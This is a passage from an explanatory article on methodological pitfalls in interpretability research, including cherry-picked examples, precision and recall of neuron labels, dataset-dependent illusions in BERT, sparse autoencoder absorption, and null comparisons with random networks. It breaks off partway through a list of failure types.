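# Common pitfalls in interpretability research: selected examples, single methods, untested teachability and generalising from one model or task

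## What an interpretability claim says and how it can go wrong

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but they do not specify how it should get from an input to an output. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, until its outputs score well. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not know how the finished network works.

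Some researchers break a network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does and test it, which Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering. Others start from a concept that people already have, such as honesty, and search the network for a part that corresponds to it. Both approaches often produce a short statement that links some part of the network to something a person can name. Judging such a statement requires some knowledge of what can be found inside a network and of the methods researchers use to find it.

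### Activations, neurons, directions and features

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with the input, unlike the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, for each token at each layer.

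A neuron is the unit that produces one number in such a list. Early work often studied neurons one at a time, hoping that each would stand for one thing, but many do not. A single neuron may respond strongly to several kinds of input with nothing obvious in common, which researchers call polysemanticity.

For this reason, much recent work studies directions instead. A list of *d* numbers is a point in a space with *d* dimensions, and a direction in that space gives each neuron a weight. To find how far an activation *h* points along a direction *v*, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results: *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *v*<sub>d</sub>*h*<sub>d</sub>. A single neuron is the special case in which every weight but one is zero. When researchers take a direction to stand for a concept, they call it a concept vector. A space has only *d* directions at right angles to one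 another but a great many that are nearly so, so a network could store more properties than it has neurons, with a little interference between them. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this idea, the superposition hypothesis, as unproven for large language models.

A feature is a property of the input that researchers say a network represents, usually with a neuron or a direction. The word has no settled technical meaning. Barez and colleagues count a structure in activation space as a feature only if its activity both predicts a concept and causally affects it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the word for any subspace of the representation and leave experiments to determine whether the subspace means anything.

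### The instruments

A **probe** is a small classifier that learns to read a property from a network's activations. To build one for flattery, a researcher would run labelled texts through the network, record the activations *h*, and fit weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w*·*h* + *b* is high for flattering texts and low for the rest. High accuracy on new texts means the activations contain enough information to distinguish flattering texts from others.

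A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network, trained without labels, that approximates each activation *h* as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary: *h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a direction and most of the *z*'s are zero. Each item is called a latent, and its *z* is how active it is on a given token. The dictionary usually has several times as many latents as the activation has numbers. Standard training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the *z*'s, and the researcher sets the balance between the two. After training, a person or a language model looks over the texts on which a latent is most active and proposes a description.

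An **attribution method** scores how much each part of an input, or of the network, contributed to an output. For images, the scores are often shown as a heat map over the picture. Many of these methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a given pixel or word changes slightly.

In an **intervention**, the researcher changes an activation and measures the effect on the output. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or an average value, patching replaces it with the value from a run on a different input, and steering adds a multiple of a direction to it. The size of the effect is the difference in a score, such as the model's preference for the right answer, between the normal and altered runs.

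A **circuit** is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. One way to find a circuit is to intervene on the connections one after another and discard those that make little difference to the network's behaviour. The remaining connections seldom explain all of that behaviour. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance.

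### One claim taken apart

Consider an invented claim about a chat model M: "latent 4,217 of model M represents flattery." The evidence is also invented. A researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on M's activations, looked at the twenty texts on which latent 4,217 was most active, and found lavish compliments in every one. The claim goes well beyond that observation, although it sounds like a plain report of it.

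The researcher saw twenty texts, all from the top of the latent's activation range. Calling it the flattery latent generalises from these texts to all inputs, but the latent might also be mildly active on thousands of texts that contain no compliments. If every flattering text in the collection was also enthusiastic, and every other text was dry, "enthusiasm" would fit the observations just as well. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about honesty and formality, which nobody can tell apart in a set of texts where the two always occur together. They conclude that a label belongs to the latent and the comparison set jointly. The same latent could get a different label if the researcher compared it across other texts.

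A claim can also go wrong by relying on a single method. Ranking texts by a latent's activity and reading the top of the list measures when the latent is active, but not what the rest of M does with that activity, if anything. That measurement alone isn't enough to conclude that M flatters its users through latent 4,217, which is a claim about mechanism.

How serious that step is depends on what "represents" means. It could mean only that an observer can read flattery off the latent, or that M uses the latent when it produces or recognises flattery. Joshi and colleagues separate these readings using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions by the evidence they need. Correlations, including everything a probe yields, support the claim that flattery is decodable at this point in the network. If turning the latent up makes M's replies more flattering, the researcher can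 add that intervening here changes flattery under the conditions tested. For Joshi and colleagues, neither result shows that M represents flattery, because that claim means the latent is a variable in M's own computation. A direction that steers well may be a mixture of several concepts, or one of many that would have produced the effect. Evidence that the effect is specific and carries over to other kinds of text would give the stronger claim more support.

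*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses further criteria from the philosopher Harding, under which a system represents a property only if it uses the information for its task and the activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong. Latent 4,217 would then have to be capable of error, for instance by activating on sincere praise. The paper rejects the error requirement, arguing that misrepresentation alone explains nothing, so even specialists who use the word "represents" carefully do not all mean the same thing by it.

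Interpretability papers often word their claims too strongly for their methods. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the strongest reading each claim's wording allowed with what its method could establish. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% allowed a reading stronger than the method supported. The figure falls to 47% if we don't count cases that depend only on conventional phrasing, such as "the circuit" where "a circuit" would be accurate. Their coding guide lists "This feature represents the concept of deception" as an example of the strongest kind of claim. Language models annotated the claims under human oversight and agreed only moderately on how strong a given wording was. The study measured how readers could misunderstand a claim, not whether the finding behind it was sound.

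"Represents flattery" can also suggest a third claim, that a person who reads the label understands what the latent picks out. This may be false even if the other two claims are true. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that form a coherent, reusable unit inside a network but have no natural description in human language, and the English word may be only the nearest approximation. One way to test this is to teach the concept to another agent, human or machine, and see whether it does better on new cases. Without such a test, the claim that a vector corresponds to a concept others can learn is a guess.

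All the evidence comes from one model, M. The latent belongs to a dictionary that the researcher trained on M's activations, not to M itself. Different dictionaries can satisfy the training objective about equally well, so a second one might contain no close match for latent 4,217. A reader who concludes that language models have a flattery feature has generalised from one model to others. If the texts all came from customer-service chats, the reader has also generalised from one task.

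### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

The twenty texts make the label convincing to people, a quality that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce explanations that people find persuasive, but nothing in that training ties its output to what the model computed.

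Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. If people could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking explanations against a task's correct answers has a similar defect, because it rewards explanations of what the model should have done rather than what it did.

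An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model's reasons, as a thought experiment from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. A system highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's decision, but it picks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones, so their decisions improve even though every highlight misstates the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in a courtroom, where a judge might take an explanation of a reoffending prediction as the model's actual reasons.

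They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and over which regions of the input space, rather than requiring perfect faithfulness. The flattery label, for example, might be accurate enough for replies to users who share their poems but useless for restaurant reviews. An explanation is simpler than the thing it explains, so it must lose information, and the two will diverge on some inputs. A search for a single counterexample will therefore nearly always succeed, and we learn little from it.

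*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two ways an explanation can match a model. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness means that the individual steps correspond as well. The rule "compliment any user who shares creative work" might predict M's replies very well even if M produces them in some other way. For either kind of faithfulness, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds the condition that a test must be able to refute the explanation. Reading twenty texts and then choosing a label that fits them comes close to failing this condition, because people can find something in common among almost any twenty texts.

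### Two assumptions that often go unchecked

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trace much of the trouble to two assumptions that researchers too often fail to verify. These are that the method faithfully represents meaningful properties of the model, and that the individual examples faithfully represent the phenomenon they illustrate.

In the flattery case, the method is to train a sparse autoencoder and name its latents from the texts that activate them most. A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary from any activations, and a person looking for names will find some. Researchers therefore need a null comparison to learn whether the names reflect anything M acquired in training. This means running the same analysis on a system that certainly lacks the structure in question, such as a network with random weights. If that network also yielded a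 clear flattery latent, the one in M would be much weaker evidence of something learned in training.

The assumption about examples can fail even when the method is sound. Leavitt and Morcos use an example from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár of a neuron that responds to images of random noise. A procedure that computes the neuron's ideal input may return a plain grey square, while the images that actually activate it look like television static. This happens because noise images are points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and nearly all of them lie in a thin shell at a fixed distance from the centre. The grey square is at the centre, where there are almost no noise images. The square is an extreme case by construction, but the top twenty texts for a latent are also extreme cases.

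Leavitt and Morcos partly blame visualisations, since a vivid picture can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They regard intuition as the proper source of hypotheses, but they want the hypotheses stated so that they can be proved false. They rework one example in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to be proved false. "We should find feature-selective neurons" could be proved false, but finding some would not show that they matter. Their final version predicts that removing a neuron selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity, and they contrast this with a rival prediction about directions that span many neurons.

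We can test the flattery claim the same way. If M relies on latent 4,217 to flatter, setting that latent to zero should make M's replies less flattering on prompts that weren't used to choose its label. Flattery should drop more than it does when we zero other latents that are about as active, and M's ordinary politeness should not change. Any of these predictions could turn out to be false. If they all held, they would support the claim only for M and for prompts like those tested.

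## Selecting the examples that fit

The twenty texts behind the flattery label came from the top of a list of all the texts, sorted by how active latent 4,217 is, so anyone could repeat the selection. Papers often show a few texts or images that match a claim without saying how the researchers found them, how many others they looked at, or what those others contained. Cherry-picking means showing cases because they support a claim without saying how they were chosen. A researcher can do this without being dishonest, for example by scrolling through examples and saving the clearest ones for a figure. A survey of the field, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), still lists "cherry-picked" achievements among the challenges facing interpretability.

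Choosing examples is often legitimate. Examples can illustrate a claim that other evidence already supports, so a paper that has tested the flattery label on a thousand random texts can print whichever three are easiest to read. In an exploratory search, a researcher looks for striking cases to form a hypothesis, then tests it on cases that played no part in the search. An existence proof needs only one case, because it claims only that something sometimes happens. If someone shows that M used latent 4,217 to produce one compliment, then M can do so, however long it took to find the example. The mistake is to treat examples chosen for any of these purposes as evidence of how often something happens.

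### How little five good examples prove

Suppose the flattery label is poor and fits only 20% of the texts that activate latent 4,217. A researcher reads 50 of these texts, drawn at random, hoping to find five for a figure. On average ten will fit. The probability of finding at least five is one minus the probability of finding four or fewer:

1 − Σ<sub>k=0…4</sub> C(50, *k*) × 0.2<sup>k</sup> × 0.8<sup>50−k</sup> ≈ 0.98

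Here C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* texts from 50. If the researcher had instead promised to print the first five texts drawn, the probability that all five fit would be 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03%.

A good label, by contrast, might fit 90% of the activating texts. A search through 50 texts will almost certainly turn up five that fit this label too, so readers learn almost nothing from five selected texts about whether the label is good or poor. Five random texts that all fit are much more informative, because this happens 59% of the time with the good label and 0.03% of the time with the poor one, a ratio of more than 1,800 to 1. The figure in the paper could look identical whether the texts were selected or random. A misleading figure is even more likely if the researcher can also choose among thousands of latents.

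Readers can't easily detect cherry-picking. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations that tell people what change to an input would have altered a model's decision, such as a higher income on a loan application. Many changes may work, so whoever supplies the explanation can choose a convenient one. The paper concludes that even under strong transparency assumptions, this choice can look the same as ordinary variation. An outsider who reproduces the stated procedure still can't tell whether the supplier followed it, or whether they left out other explanations.

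### Precision, recall and the top of the list

A label for a latent or a neuron can be wrong in two ways. The neuron may stay inactive on inputs that fit the label, or it may activate on inputs that don't. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron will activate and measure the two kinds of error separately:

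- **Precision** is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron.
- **Recall** is the share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the label.

Suppose 1,000 texts activate latent 4,217, and 200 of them are flattering. The whole collection contains 400 flattering texts. If we use the label "flattery" to predict which texts activate the latent, the label's recall is 200/1,000, or 20%, and its precision is 200/400, or 50%. Precision and recall swap if we instead treat the latent as a detector of flattery, so it's worth checking which way round a paper uses the terms.

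Reading the most active texts shows recall only at the top of the latent's range. Suppose 10,000 texts in a larger collection activate the latent, and the label fits all of the top 100, 60% of the next 900 and 10% of the remaining 9,000. Anyone who reads only the top twenty will find that the label fits every one, yet recall over the whole range is 15.4%. Weak activations might hardly affect what M does, but that is a separate claim that needs its own test. Even if it is true, the label describes only the latent's strong activations.

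The top of the list contains no information about precision, because flattering texts that leave the latent at zero can't appear there, however many there are. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary neuron that activates on pets. Pictures of two dogs and a cat activate it, while pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo don't. "Animal" fits the three active pictures as well as "pet" does, and it wrongly predicts activity only on the other three.

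Oikarinen and colleagues used this idea to test 18 metrics that researchers use, or could use, to score labels. They took neurons with known correct concepts and corrupted the concept labels, either by deleting half of them at random or by adding wrong ones until the concept covered twice as many inputs. A sound metric should give a lower score after either change. Adding wrong labels did not lower recall for any neuron. To pass a test, a metric had to fall for more than 90% of neurons, and only five metrics passed every test. These included the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the correlation between the concept and the activations.

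Adding some random inputs doesn't solve the problem. Many evaluations take half their inputs from those that activate the neuron most and choose the other half at random. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs uniformly, correlation detected the extra labels for 99.9% of neurons, but with this mixture it detected them for only 60%. Huang and colleagues explain why with the example of a neuron that activates on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but a handful of random texts will rarely include "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, five random texts have about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake.

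Huang and colleagues also checked how much this matters for real labels. An OpenAI team had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and had scored each description on five top-activating texts and five random ones. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. For each one, they had another model write sentences containing words and phrases that fitted the description, and they searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on a sentence about a Wednesday class but not on one about shopping on Thursday, and also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Since these were the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons, the descriptions of the rest are unlikely to be better.

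### The BERT illusion

Even when the texts that most activate a neuron clearly share a theme, the theme may reflect the collection they were drawn from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as a 1940 air battle. In a collection of novels, they were about characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a convincing label for the neuron, but the label would have depended on the collection.

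To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through an unmodified BERT:

| Dataset | Contents | Sentences or passages |
|---|---|---|
| Quora Question Pairs | questions from Quora | 164,246 |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 |
| Wikipedia | random sample of English Wikipedia | 203,736 |
| Toronto BookCorpus | sentences from online novels | 198,085 |

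The researchers represented each sentence by the 768 activations in the final layer at a marker that opens the input. Annotators then read sets of ten sentences and recorded any property the sentences shared, whether a topic, a phrase or a similar form. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, others contained the ten that scored highest along a random direction, and the rest contained ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not how its sentences had been chosen.

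Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets, so the patterns weren't simply noise. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, at 82%. The patterns also changed with the dataset. The annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets, where a neuron with one stable meaning would have had one. The study doesn't report how often a neuron's label survived a change of dataset, but an automatic count of common words gives a rough idea. In any single dataset, about a quarter of the neuron–word pairs showed a trend, with the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a trend in all four datasets, or roughly one in fourteen of the trends found in a single dataset.

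Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The first is that each dataset covers a narrow part of the language. A simple linear classifier could identify most sentences' dataset from their activations, so the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. The furthest sentences along a given direction therefore come from a different region for each dataset.

The top sentences look alike because BERT places similar sentences close together. The few at the far end of a direction are often neighbours that share a subject, even if the direction has nothing to do with that subject. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this by comparing the distances among the top sentences with the distances from each top sentence to its nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions in which annotators had seen a pattern than for the others. Finally, some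 patterns probably depended on who was reading, since one annotator reported 0.56 patterns for each direction examined and another reported 1.6.

The study is a limited guide to current work. Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, used one number per neuron for a whole sentence, and looked at other layers only informally. They found far more word trends shared by all four datasets than chance would produce, so they don't conclude that BERT has no stable directions. But the study does establish that a coherent list of top examples can come from a direction with no consistent meaning.

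### Latents that miss their own concept

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly because neurons are hard to label, and the top examples for a latent often look cleaner than those for a neuron. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether latents also activate on new texts of the same kind. They used a dictionary of about a million latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For each latent, they showed a language model 15 activating snippets, asked it to write ten similar ones and measured the fraction that activated the latent, which they call its sensitivity. This fraction is close to the precision a perfect description would have. The procedure uses no description, so a badly worded label can't cause a low score.

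Most of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability activated on more than half of the new texts, but 82 (6%) did not, and 23 of those activated on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were really similar to the original examples, Tian and colleagues had human judges compare them blind. The judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its original examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. The failures therefore came mostly from the latents rather than from poor imitations.

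The 6% may understate the problem, since Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled. They left out latents that rarely activated or that stopped activating when the surrounding text was shortened. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.92–0.94 for those with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 for those with a million, although larger dictionaries usually reconstruct activations better.

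One known cause of such gaps is feature absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied using the first letters of words. Training encourages sparse autoencoders to use few latents at a time. Suppose one latent stands for Asia and another for India. Every text about India is also about Asia, so the autoencoder can activate one latent instead of two if the India latent also encodes the information about Asia. The Asia latent then comes to represent "Asia, except India", as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the similar example of a latent for numbers, which may stop activating on dates and percentages once these have their own latents.

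To measure absorption, researchers train a probe to recognise words starting with a given letter, such as S, and use it to identify the main latent for that letter. They then look for words that the probe classifies correctly but that leave the main latent inactive. If another latent is active on such a word and points in a similar direction to the probe, they count the word as absorbed. *A is for Absorption* found higher absorption rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Researchers could not discover absorption from the main latent's top examples, because these would all start with S and would not include the words that leave the latent inactive.

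Labels can also be too narrow. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that used texts generated to activate a latent as strongly as possible. A language model described each of 512 latents from such texts, and a second model used the description to predict which unseen passages would activate the latent. With these descriptions, the second model identified only 38% of the passages that did, against 71% with a comparison set of descriptions, though it was better at rejecting passages that didn't. The descriptions apparently missed much of the latent's ordinary range because they were based on extreme texts.

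*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two cases in which a plausible label failed completely. The public website Neuronpedia described one latent as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that description didn't activate it at all. The latent responded to material about the programming language Dart. The baseline label for another latent was third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both cases were selected to show the advantages of the paper's own labelling method, so they show that such errors occur but not how often.

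### Contrary cases inside an average

Even when a paper uses every example, reporting only the average can hide the ones that don't fit. Suppose a steering vector raises a score by 2 points on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 1 point on the other 30%. The mean change is +1.1 points, so a paper could truthfully report that steering works without mentioning the prompts where it lowers the score.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note by an interpretability researcher, describes two cases. In one, researchers studied how a model completes sentences about one person giving something to another, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A latent seemed important when they averaged over the whole dataset, but its activations showed that it was involved only when the names came in one of the two possible orders. In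 the other case, researchers tried to steer a model's answers to questions about gun rights. The average moved smoothly in the intended direction, but a significant fraction of individual answers moved the opposite way.

The note recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean, which would show that results differ across examples but not why. Splitting the data in many ways until some subgroup looks different would bring back the original problem, because one eventually will by chance. Dropping examples that don't fit until the variance falls would be worse. A split such as name order is stronger evidence if the researcher chose it before looking at the results.

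### Best cases and what they are good for

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argues that cherry-picking harms the field as well as individual papers. If researchers judge methods by their best examples, they'll favour those with impressive best cases over those that are reliable on average or in the worst case. For example, a method that explains 5% of neurons beautifully and gives nonsense for the rest would look better in a figure showing three selected neurons than a method that gives a serviceable explanation of 80%. Casper thinks this is the wrong incentive for tools meant to find dangerous faults in AI systems, because the people using them can't choose which faults they will face.

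Defenders of case studies reply that such studies generate hypotheses, which an immature field needs more than precise success rates. Casper partly agrees: he considers illustrative examples valuable for building intuition and calls several of the interpretations he criticises good hypotheses. He objects to papers that go from one selected example to the next and treat the result as a conclusion. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) go further than other defenders, arguing that qualitative investigations are the best way to judge a method, just as we judge a microscope by the discoveries people make with it.

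Their paper is a good test of that defence because it consists almost entirely of case studies. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, used attribution graphs to study the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. These graphs trace how internal features influence one another as the model produces a particular output. In the best-known example, the model had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the new line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". One well-tested poem like this is enough to support the claim that the model sometimes plans a rhyme in advance.

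Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples in the paper are successes, which they call existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They also report finding features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. They don't know whether the model improvised in the other half or their tools missed the plan.

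Without this disclosure, readers might take a long series of clear diagrams as a sign that the method usually works. Its chance of success on a new prompt is probably closer to one in four, and possibly lower for complicated behaviour if the failures were concentrated there. The figure is still rough. Lindsey and colleagues say it is hard to quantify, don't give the number of prompts, and decided themselves what counted as satisfying. Even their successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. They therefore conclude that if their present methods failed to find a problem, that would be very weak evidence that a model is safe. These disclosures answer much of Casper's worry about this paper, but they don't show whether a rival method would have succeeded on more of the same prompts.

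### Sampling so that failures can show up

The simplest remedy is to draw examples at random and state how many were drawn. The sample needn't be huge, but five is too few for a strong claim, because a label that fits only 55% of activating texts will still fit all five about one time in twenty. Twenty successes out of twenty rule out a fit below 86% with 95% confidence, and 59 out of 59 rule out a fit below 95%. A paper can still print three vivid cases if it also gives the count from the random sample.

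A random sample of activating texts will usually consist mostly of weak activations, because these are usually the most common. A researcher who wants to know whether the latent's meaning changes with activation strength can divide the range into bands and sample from each. The results should be kept separate or weighted by the number of texts in each band. In the earlier example with 10,000 texts, an unweighted average over the three bands would give a recall of 57%, when the true figure was 15.4%.

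None of this tests precision, which requires texts that fit the label whether or not they activate the latent. A random sample of ordinary text won't contain enough examples of a rare concept, so researchers have to search for them or write them. They also need texts on which the label predicts no activity, including some that closely resemble texts that fit the label. For the flattery label, one of these could be a glowing restaurant review, which has the enthusiasm of flattery but doesn't flatter the reader.

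In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rank the evidence for a latent's label. They class the evidence as weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, and as moderate if the label predicts activity on positive and negative examples that were not used to write it. Stronger evidence requires difficult negatives and deliberate counterexamples, and the label must also distinguish the latent from similar ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets because this would also have exposed the changing labels in BERT.

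Reporting failures takes the least extra work, because the researcher has already seen them. A paper can state how many latents, prompts or images the team examined, how many fitted the claim, and what happened with the rest. These counts mean more if the team fixed its selection rule in advance. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* also recommends setting constraints before generating explanations rather than trying to detect selection later. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups of features before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they couldn't adjust a label to suit the result.

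## Explanations that a random network also yields

A fair sample and a full count protect against convenient examples, but a high count can still reflect something other than what the model learned. Suppose a label fits 90% of the texts in a random sample that activate latent 4,217. If researchers ran the same analysis on a network with random weights and again found labels that fit 90% of the time, the figure would not be evidence of what M learned in training. Researchers can check for this with a null comparison that uses the same settings and scoring.

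### The dead salmon and multiple comparisons

In the best-known null comparison of this kind, from neuroscience, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks into which a scan divides space. The difference was significant at *p* < 0.001 in 16 voxels, meaning that noise alone would produce a difference that large in a given voxel less than once in a thousand tries. Several of these voxels formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

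At a threshold of one in a thousand, testing 8,064 voxels should give about 8 false positives (8,064 × 0.001), even in a dead fish. This is the problem of multiple comparisons, in which a test that rarely gives a false positive will give many if researchers run it often enough. Noise also tends to affect neighbouring voxels together, so false positives can form clusters that look like real activity.

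Some corrections limit the chance of getting even one false positive. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Other corrections limit the expected share of false positives among the reported results. Bennett and colleagues applied one correction of each kind and found no significant voxels, even when they relaxed the threshold to 0.25.

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers even more chances to find something that looks meaningful. If all 73,728 latents in a dictionary were meaningless but one in a thousand looked coherent by luck, about 74 would look coherent, enough to fill a long appendix. With a Bonferroni correction, keeping the chance of even one such latent below 5% would require a test that a meaningless latent passes less than once in about 1.5 million tries. Luck at a rate of one in a thousand could not, however, produce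 20,000 coherent latents.

That rate is invented, however, and researchers have to measure the true one with a null comparison. It may be far higher than one in a thousand. In the BERT study, annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of sentences drawn from random directions.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

In interpretability, the practice goes back largely to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which applied it to attribution methods for images. Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. A heat map that reflects what the classifier learned should change as the learned weights are replaced. Maps from the plain gradient and from a method called GradCAM did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the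 gradient back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks can memorise their training images but can't learn any real connection between images and labels. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

Some methods' failures are hard to see. Integrated Gradients roughly multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so the input image remains visible in the map even if the gradient is noise. With random weights in several blocks, the map still showed the outline of a bird, but its pattern of positive and negative scores was no longer related to that of the original map. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

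Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a method isn't necessarily faulty if it gives similar maps for a trained and a random network. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network relies on it and a random network may respond to it too, so a good method could highlight it for both. They therefore built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from any map for a random one. In one task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

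So Guided Backpropagation does depend on the model, at least on some tasks, and it failed the original test partly because of the choice of images. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence for this is weak, because they show example maps, which can mislead, rather than similarity scores. They accept that a method that ignores the model is useless for explaining it, but they worry that the revised test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient or Guided Backpropagation over the other, since both pass.

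### Sentiment in a random BERT

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, carried out the equivalent of the salmon experiment on a language model. They gave BERT entirely random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. At each layer they averaged the activations over each sentence and found the principal components, the directions along which the averages vary most. Some of these components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at *p* < 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than guessing, even though this BERT had not been trained.

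Like the salmon's voxels, the weak correlations are probably due to chance. Méloux and colleagues tested many components at many layers without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect the correlations to survive a correction. The probe can succeed without luck, because random layers scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them. A sentence containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "superb", and a probe can learn which differences go with which label. The information is in the activations, so correcting for multiple comparisons wouldn't remove the probe's success, but that success doesn't show that BERT worked out the sentiment.

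A larger experiment separates the two problems more clearly. Méloux and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 sentences using the ordinary trained BERT, and did the same with 100 copies that had random weights. They calculated

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (100 + 1)

so that the trained network would have to beat nearly all the random ones to count as significantly better. Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks. This doesn't prove that BERT learns nothing about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a more sensitive test might confirm it. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, BERT's middle layers did beat the random networks, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline that always guesses the most common answer.

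Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the random seed, the sample or the settings, or the researcher did not correct for multiple comparisons.
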